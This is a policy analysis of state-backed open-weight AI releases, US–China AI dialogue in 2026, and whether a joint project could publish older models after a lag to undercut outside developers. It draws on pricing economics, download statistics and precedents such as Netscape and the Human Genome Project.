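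The US government has also funded open models directly. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the research institute Ai2 to build fully open models for science, of which $75 million was public money. This subsidy was tied to openness, which is the kind of evidence of state backing that is hardest to find in China. Robinson and colleagues estimate that a single leading training run that year cost about seven times the public share, so the public money could not have kept a model close to the frontier.

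OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the Action Plan came out. It had announced an open model in March and then postponed it twice, so the timing does not suggest a political release.

American policy has since been inconsistent. *Just Security* argues against a proposal to restrict open-weight releases by American developers, because foreign governments, universities and start-ups would then build on Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The order protects an American market from Chinese models, unlike a spoiler's strategy of sending its own models into a rival's market.

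A project of middle powers that left out the United States would have to account for American open releases even if Washington had no wish to harm it. Nvidia can recover the cost of an open model by selling the chips that run it, so releasing one may be profitable without any subsidy. If the US government sponsored releases, it could offer developers far more computing power than China can. The middle powers' reliance on American chips would also give Washington a more direct way to hold them back than publishing models.

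### When a sponsor would stop

A government that backs open releases also makes the models available to its own enemies, so it might stop once models became dangerous to it. Webster thinks the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to close its models because dissidents can use them, though people often predict that it will. Chinese internet users go through several layers of identity checks, developers build some political censorship into the weights, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A dissident group that overcame these obstacles would still have to reach the public over platforms that the state monitors.

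He considers cyber attacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger, though they had not yet led Beijing to act by August. The October draft suggests that this was changing. The Commerce Ministry justified the draft by citing the risk that non-state actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had predicted in July that China would have to accept that some models eventually become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

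A government sponsoring open releases would weigh its own losses against its rival's, and might keep publishing models longer than the joint project would consider safe. It could accept some attacks at home if it expected criminals to do most of their damage abroad. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, already says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A sponsor would have less reason to accept the risk of biological weapons, since an epidemic could spread back to the country that published the model. The project could therefore probably rely on a sponsor's self-interest to end releases sooner over biological risks than over hacking.

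### What a project could offer

Joining the project changes a state's incentives most, because a member with a share of the project's income would lose money whenever its own companies undercut the project, and would gain a say in how fast the project moved. However, an outside government that suspects the project of being a tool of its rival may value its independence more than a minority vote.

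The project could instead pay developers to keep their weights private. With a payment of p, a developer stays closed if c + p > o + s. If the earlier company's government pays it $0.7 billion to publish, the project would have to offer more than $0.2 billion a year, and the government could raise its own payment in response. Every other developer near the frontier would ask for the same, and new ones might train a model mainly to be paid for withholding it. An agreement with the government would avoid much of this, because one promise could bind all its companies.

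Chips are the obvious thing to offer China, since Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests in September. But more chips would also speed up the developers that the project wanted to restrain, and chips are hard to take back after delivery. Renting China computing power in the members' data centres would be safer, because the members could switch it off as soon as a forbidden model appeared.

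Both sides could also promise not to let their companies publish models above an agreed level of capability. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, since a developer cannot release a model to the public in secret. But nobody could undo a breach, so each side would rely on the other's fear of losing future benefits. The promise would be easier for China to keep than for the United States. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing, by legal or other means. No existing American statute clearly gives the US government that power, so China could reasonably ask Congress to act first.

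Third countries would want compensation too. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology to others. Limiting the publication of model weights would remove such countries' cheapest access to strong models unless the project provided an alternative.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

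The United States and China now have a forum where they could discuss such limits. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up a dialogue on AI when they met in New York on 20 September 2026. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. That ruled out the most obvious concession the United States could have offered in return for Chinese restraint. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

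Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue there would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. After the meeting, he announced an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side's public account mentions open weights.

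Trump's position shifted within days. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI. On 20 November, back at the White House, he said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

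Open weights are most likely to reach the agenda through testing. If the two governments agreed on how to measure a model's hacking ability, they could later agree to stop companies from publishing models that scored too high. Other statements from both governments make this harder. Bessent calls America's lead over China the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for developing AI quickly. China's Foreign Ministry has dismissed American calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", and its Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) has accused Washington of inventing grounds for sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have tariffs to decide on.

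## Evidence on releasing older models openly to displace outside developers

If governments cannot agree to limit open releases, a joint project could try to make them unprofitable by publishing its own older models. In a lagged release, the project would keep a model to itself or sell access to it for some months, then publish the weights with better safeguards than outsiders usually provide. Outside developers would lose users, and the project would hope that they also lost the money for their next model.

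In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman suggested to OpenAI's board that the company openly release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI released no such model at the time. Its next open-weight language model came out in August 2025, when several Chinese developers already had strong ones.

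### Why a free model might deter a rival

Economists speak of limit pricing when a leader keeps its price low enough to make entry unprofitable. A newcomer enters the market only if

(p − m) × q > F

where p is the price, m is the cost of serving one unit, q is the number of units it expects to sell and F is the fixed cost of entry, here mostly training. Suppose an outside developer would spend $500 million on training, expects to process 1,000 trillion tokens and pays $0.30 per million tokens for computing. It has to charge more than $0.80 per million to make a profit. A leader that charges $0.75 keeps it out and, with the same computing costs, still earns $0.45 on every million tokens.

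A leader that publishes its weights gives up that margin, because hosting companies compete the price down towards $0.30. The newcomer then earns almost nothing to offset its $500 million. It loses customers, investors expect less from its next training run, and it spends less on that run or gives up. The floor then rises more slowly, which is what a joint project would want.

A well-known weakness of limit pricing, in which a market leader keeps its price low to deter newcomers, is that the leader often earns more by raising its price once a newcomer has paid to enter. A newcomer that foresees this has no reason to stay out. Publishing a model's weights solves this problem at that model's level of capability, because the project cannot take the weights back. But an outsider can aim for a higher level, where the project has made no such commitment.

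In the 1990s, Microsoft gave away Internet Explorer to compete with Netscape, which charged businesses for its browser. Netscape made its browser free in January 1998, and AOL agreed to buy the company that November. The free price was only part of the cause, because Microsoft also made restrictive contracts with computer makers and internet providers, and an American appeals court later found many of those contracts unlawful. Netscape responded by publishing its source code, from which Mozilla later developed Firefox. A developer that can no longer sell its product may therefore turn to open release, which a joint project would be trying to discourage.

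Microsoft could afford to give away its browser because it sold Windows. The project would need to fund its free models by selling newer closed ones or through contributions from its members. It would lose fairly little income by releasing the older models. If customers moved on as quickly as they do in Vercel's data, a model's use would fall to about 35 per cent of its peak after three months and 8 per cent after six. This also suggests that few people would want a model that old, even for free, if a newer one were available.

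### When to publish

Suppose the project and the outsiders both advance at 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 points a month. Outsiders publish a match for each of the project's models after L months, and the project publishes the model itself after R months. The project's newest published model then leads the outsiders' by

1.25 × (L − R) points

If outside developers are four months behind the project, a model that the project releases openly after six months would come out two months after their equivalent and be 2.5 points weaker than their latest model, so it would displace little. A model released after three months would come out a month before their equivalent and lead by 1.25 points. But the project itself would then determine the minimum capability openly available to everyone, and defenders would have three months to prepare instead of four.

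| Outsiders' lag | Basis for the estimate | Project publishes after 3 months | Project publishes after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level | 3.75 points behind |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for early 2026 | 1.25 points ahead | 2.5 points behind |
| 6 months | CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | 3.75 points ahead | Level |
| 8 months | CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.25 points ahead | 2.5 points ahead |

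The same schedule could therefore succeed or fail depending on which measurement is right. A lead of 1.25 points would also be hard to notice, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model can span almost 11 points. The project might have to publish within a month or two to offer something visibly better.

Instead of following a fixed release schedule, the project could keep a tested model in reserve and publish it as soon as an outside developer began offering something comparable. Moonshot and Z.ai each sold access for about two weeks before they published the weights of K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The project could publish first during a gap like that, which would make that level of capability openly available only slightly earlier than otherwise. Outside developers who expected this could not count on having the best open model even briefly.

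The choice also depends on which capabilities the project leaves out of the released model. If outsiders trail the project by Epoch AI's estimates of four months in general and six to seven months in cyber capabilities, publishing a complete model after three months would put the project one month ahead of them in ordinary work, but would make the model's hacking abilities public three to four months early. If the project waited six months, those abilities would become public at most a month early, but outsiders would already have something better for ordinary work. The two lags come from different periods and methods, so the exact harm from early release is uncertain, but it is probably larger than the commercial gain.

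It would be better to release models early without their hacking abilities, but Moonshot's attempt to filter these out of K3.1 Pro had little effect. Knowledge of biological weapons looks easier to remove, so an early release is more defensible if the project is mainly worried about those weapons than if it is mainly worried about hacking.

### Releases that resemble the proposal

American companies have released several open-weight models partly to compete with Chinese ones, but most were new, smaller models rather than older flagships.

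| Release | Place in the developer's range | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | New models, weaker than the closed o3 | 79 million downloads by spring 2026 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron | Open models from a company that sells chips | 30.7 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Google, Gemma | Small open models alongside the closed Gemini | About 10 per cent of new derivative models up to March 2026 |
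| Meta, Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Small model for personal computers | Too recent for the data below |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Version of an existing flagship | Too recent for the data below |

The figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models. Competition with China was seldom the only motive for these releases. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI also wanted to serve businesses that needed flexible models, and that its shrinking lead made a fully closed approach harder to justify. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Zuckerberg presented Muse Glimmer in terms of competition, calling for fewer American restrictions on training data so that open models could compete with foreign ones.

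Muse Spark Open is the closest of these to a lagged release. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that on 10 August Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's top model. Meta published them on 15 October, at least 66 days after the model came into use. The news site Arab48 reported that Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder models on its own services. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against the company's own release criteria before publishing the weights.

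In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. But in Meta's own tests it scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, against 85 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot had launched in July. It did better than K3 at choosing and using software tools. Even with a lag of little more than two months, Meta's model trailed K3 at programming because Meta did not start from the frontier. A joint project that included the leading closed developers would have stronger models to release.

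The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign that Nathan Lambert launched in 2025, wants the United States to build leading open models to gain influence over what others build. It argues that open research made the country a leader in AI and that researchers and businesses, including American ones, are now turning to Chinese open models. The campaign would welcome more capable models being openly available if Americans built them. A joint project that wanted to slow the spread of dangerous abilities could use the campaign's methods but would need to publish much less.

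### Whether Chinese models lost ground

American open models did not displace Chinese ones overall. Lambert and Brand's download counts show Chinese models overtaking American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extending their lead. The percentages below are calculated from their totals.

| Developers' region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Share of downloads added in that year |
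|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million (29%) | 1,150 million (56%) | 62% |
| United States | 177 million (52%) | 723 million (35%) | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million (19%) | 163 million (8%) | 6% |

China's lead in downloads grew from 23 million at the end of July 2025, a few days before OpenAI published gpt-oss, to 428 million by March 2026. The Chinese share of new derivative models had reached 70 per cent by February 2026. Nvidia had 30.7 million downloads over eight months, fewer than Alibaba's Qwen models received in six average days that February.

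Later figures show no reversal. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models in its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count.

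gpt-oss did much better within its own size class. By May 2026 people had downloaded the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million times. The five Chinese models among the ten most downloaded with 100 to 250 billion parameters had 19.5 million between them. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that OpenAI's were the only models from a new provider in late 2025 that showed signs of shifting overall downloads. Chinese models might have gained even more without them, but the data cannot show whether gpt-oss took users from Qwen or attracted people who would otherwise have used a closed model.

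Downloads are also a poor measure of competition near the frontier. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads on Hugging Face, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. A hosting company may download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. On OpenRouter, which counts tokens processed, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026, an even stronger trend than in downloads.

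Open models can displace one another quickly. Mistral led in early 2024, followed by Meta's Llama and then Qwen. Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, after the disappointing release of Llama 4. Qwen gained its position by releasing models often, in many sizes and under a permissive licence. According to the podcast PodRocket, gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 and Gemma 4 show that American models can also gain users quickly when they perform competitively and have a truly permissive licence. These cases support the idea that a good free model takes users from other free models, but the successful developers mostly released new models rather than ones they had held back.

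### The Human Genome Project and Celera

A publicly funded project once undercut a private rival by giving away its results. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer set up Celera to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the data. The international Human Genome Project planned to finish in 2005 and was already putting new sequence online within about a day. Its funders responded to Celera by increasing their support and scheduling an earlier rough draft, and both sides announced drafts in June 2000. Celera found subscribers, but the improving free data eroded the subscription's value. The company turned to drug development, closed the subscription business in 2005 and placed its sequence data in a public database.

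Free release worked for the public genome project, but the project released its data without any lag and had to speed up. That makes it a poor precedent for a joint AI project, which would release older models freely to gain time. The comparison also fails because the genome was a fixed target. Once the public sequence was good enough, Celera could not produce a much better one the following year, whereas an AI developer can return with a stronger model within months.

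Celera also depended on selling the data that its rival gave away, whereas many outside AI developers already give their models away and earn money in other ways. But Celera used the public data in its own assembly, just as outsiders could build on weights that a joint project published.

### Rivals that do not need the revenue

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba treats its open models as infrastructure that brings people to its platforms. Alibaba could host the project's free model on its cloud and still profit. Nvidia sells chips regardless of which model runs on them. Moonshot and Z.ai are more exposed to displacement because they depend more on selling access to their models and attracting investors.

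A government could also keep an exposed developer in business. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which would earn $2 billion a year with a closed model and $1.5 billion with an open one, has yearly costs of $1.2 billion. If the project's release halves both incomes, the company loses money either way and stops training, unless a government pays it $0.45 billion a year to keep publishing. Before the release, the government would have needed to pay $0.5 billion a year to make publishing as profitable as keeping the model closed. A lagged release could therefore eliminate private developers and still leave a state-backed one cheap to support.

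### Building on the project's weights

Publication would also let outsiders skip pretraining, the stage that chip controls are most likely to hinder. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning alone, and could do the same with a project model. According to The AI Wire, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models. If the project's published model led by only a point or two, an outsider might gain that much within weeks and retake the lead among open models.

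A licence could forbid this. xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025 under terms that one engineer described as anti-competitive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Such terms might restrain a company with customers or assets in the member states but would have little effect in China.

Users can train away an openly released model's safeguards, and the project could not withdraw a flawed model, so better safeguards are less of an advantage than they first appear. The outsiders' earlier models would also remain in circulation, so a criminal could use whichever model was easiest to misuse, even if other users, such as hospitals, switched to the safer one. The safety benefit would have to come from outsiders not building stronger models, and there is no clear case so far of an open release stopping a rival from building one.

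### A schedule that continues during a pause

The project would have to keep releasing models, because users switch to newer ones quickly and a single release deters investment only until it is out of date. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release Grok 3 openly in about six months. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that xAI had not done so a year later. If a joint project missed its release dates in the same way, rivals would discount its promises too.

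Keeping a promise to release its models after a fixed delay would make it harder for the project to slow down. If it published every model three months after first using it and then halted development, its last model would become public three months into the halt, and its lead would be gone. In the earlier illustration, the same project could halt for at least 6.4 months before outsiders caught up. It could also suspend its releases, but outsiders would then soon have the best open model again and win back the users and investment that the releases had taken from them. Lagged release therefore suits a project that expects to keep advancing, but does little for one that wants a long pause.

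### Smaller models and free access

The project could reduce these risks by publishing only small or specialised models. Lambert sees unmet demand from businesses for cheap models that do repetitive tasks well, and notes that many users set up an open model once and never replace it. Such models would need fewer updates and would add little to the most dangerous capabilities. One company with much stronger models has released a model of this size, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters.

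However, small releases would mainly take users from Qwen, whose owner has a large cloud business, rather than from Moonshot or Z.ai, which more often set the floor. Those two developers publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. A specialised medical or legal model might take some of their paying customers, but it would not replace a general model for programming or agents.

Free hosted access avoids most of the dangers of publication. The project would keep the weights, so it could monitor use, correct mistakes and withdraw the model during an emergency. But it would have to pay for the computing. Serving all the traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace would cost about $1.2 billion a year at the average price customers paid there in September 2026, which was $0.14 per million tokens. Demand would rise once the service was free, but a quota per user would limit the cost.

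Free access would not satisfy governments and companies that want to run a model on their own servers, and outsiders could distil the model unless the project guarded it well. But free access could attract many of the price-sensitive customers who now pay Moonshot or DeepSeek, and the project could withdraw it at any time. It is therefore a better first step than releasing a full model after a lag. The project could reserve such a release for cases where an outsider was about to publish an equally capable model anyway.
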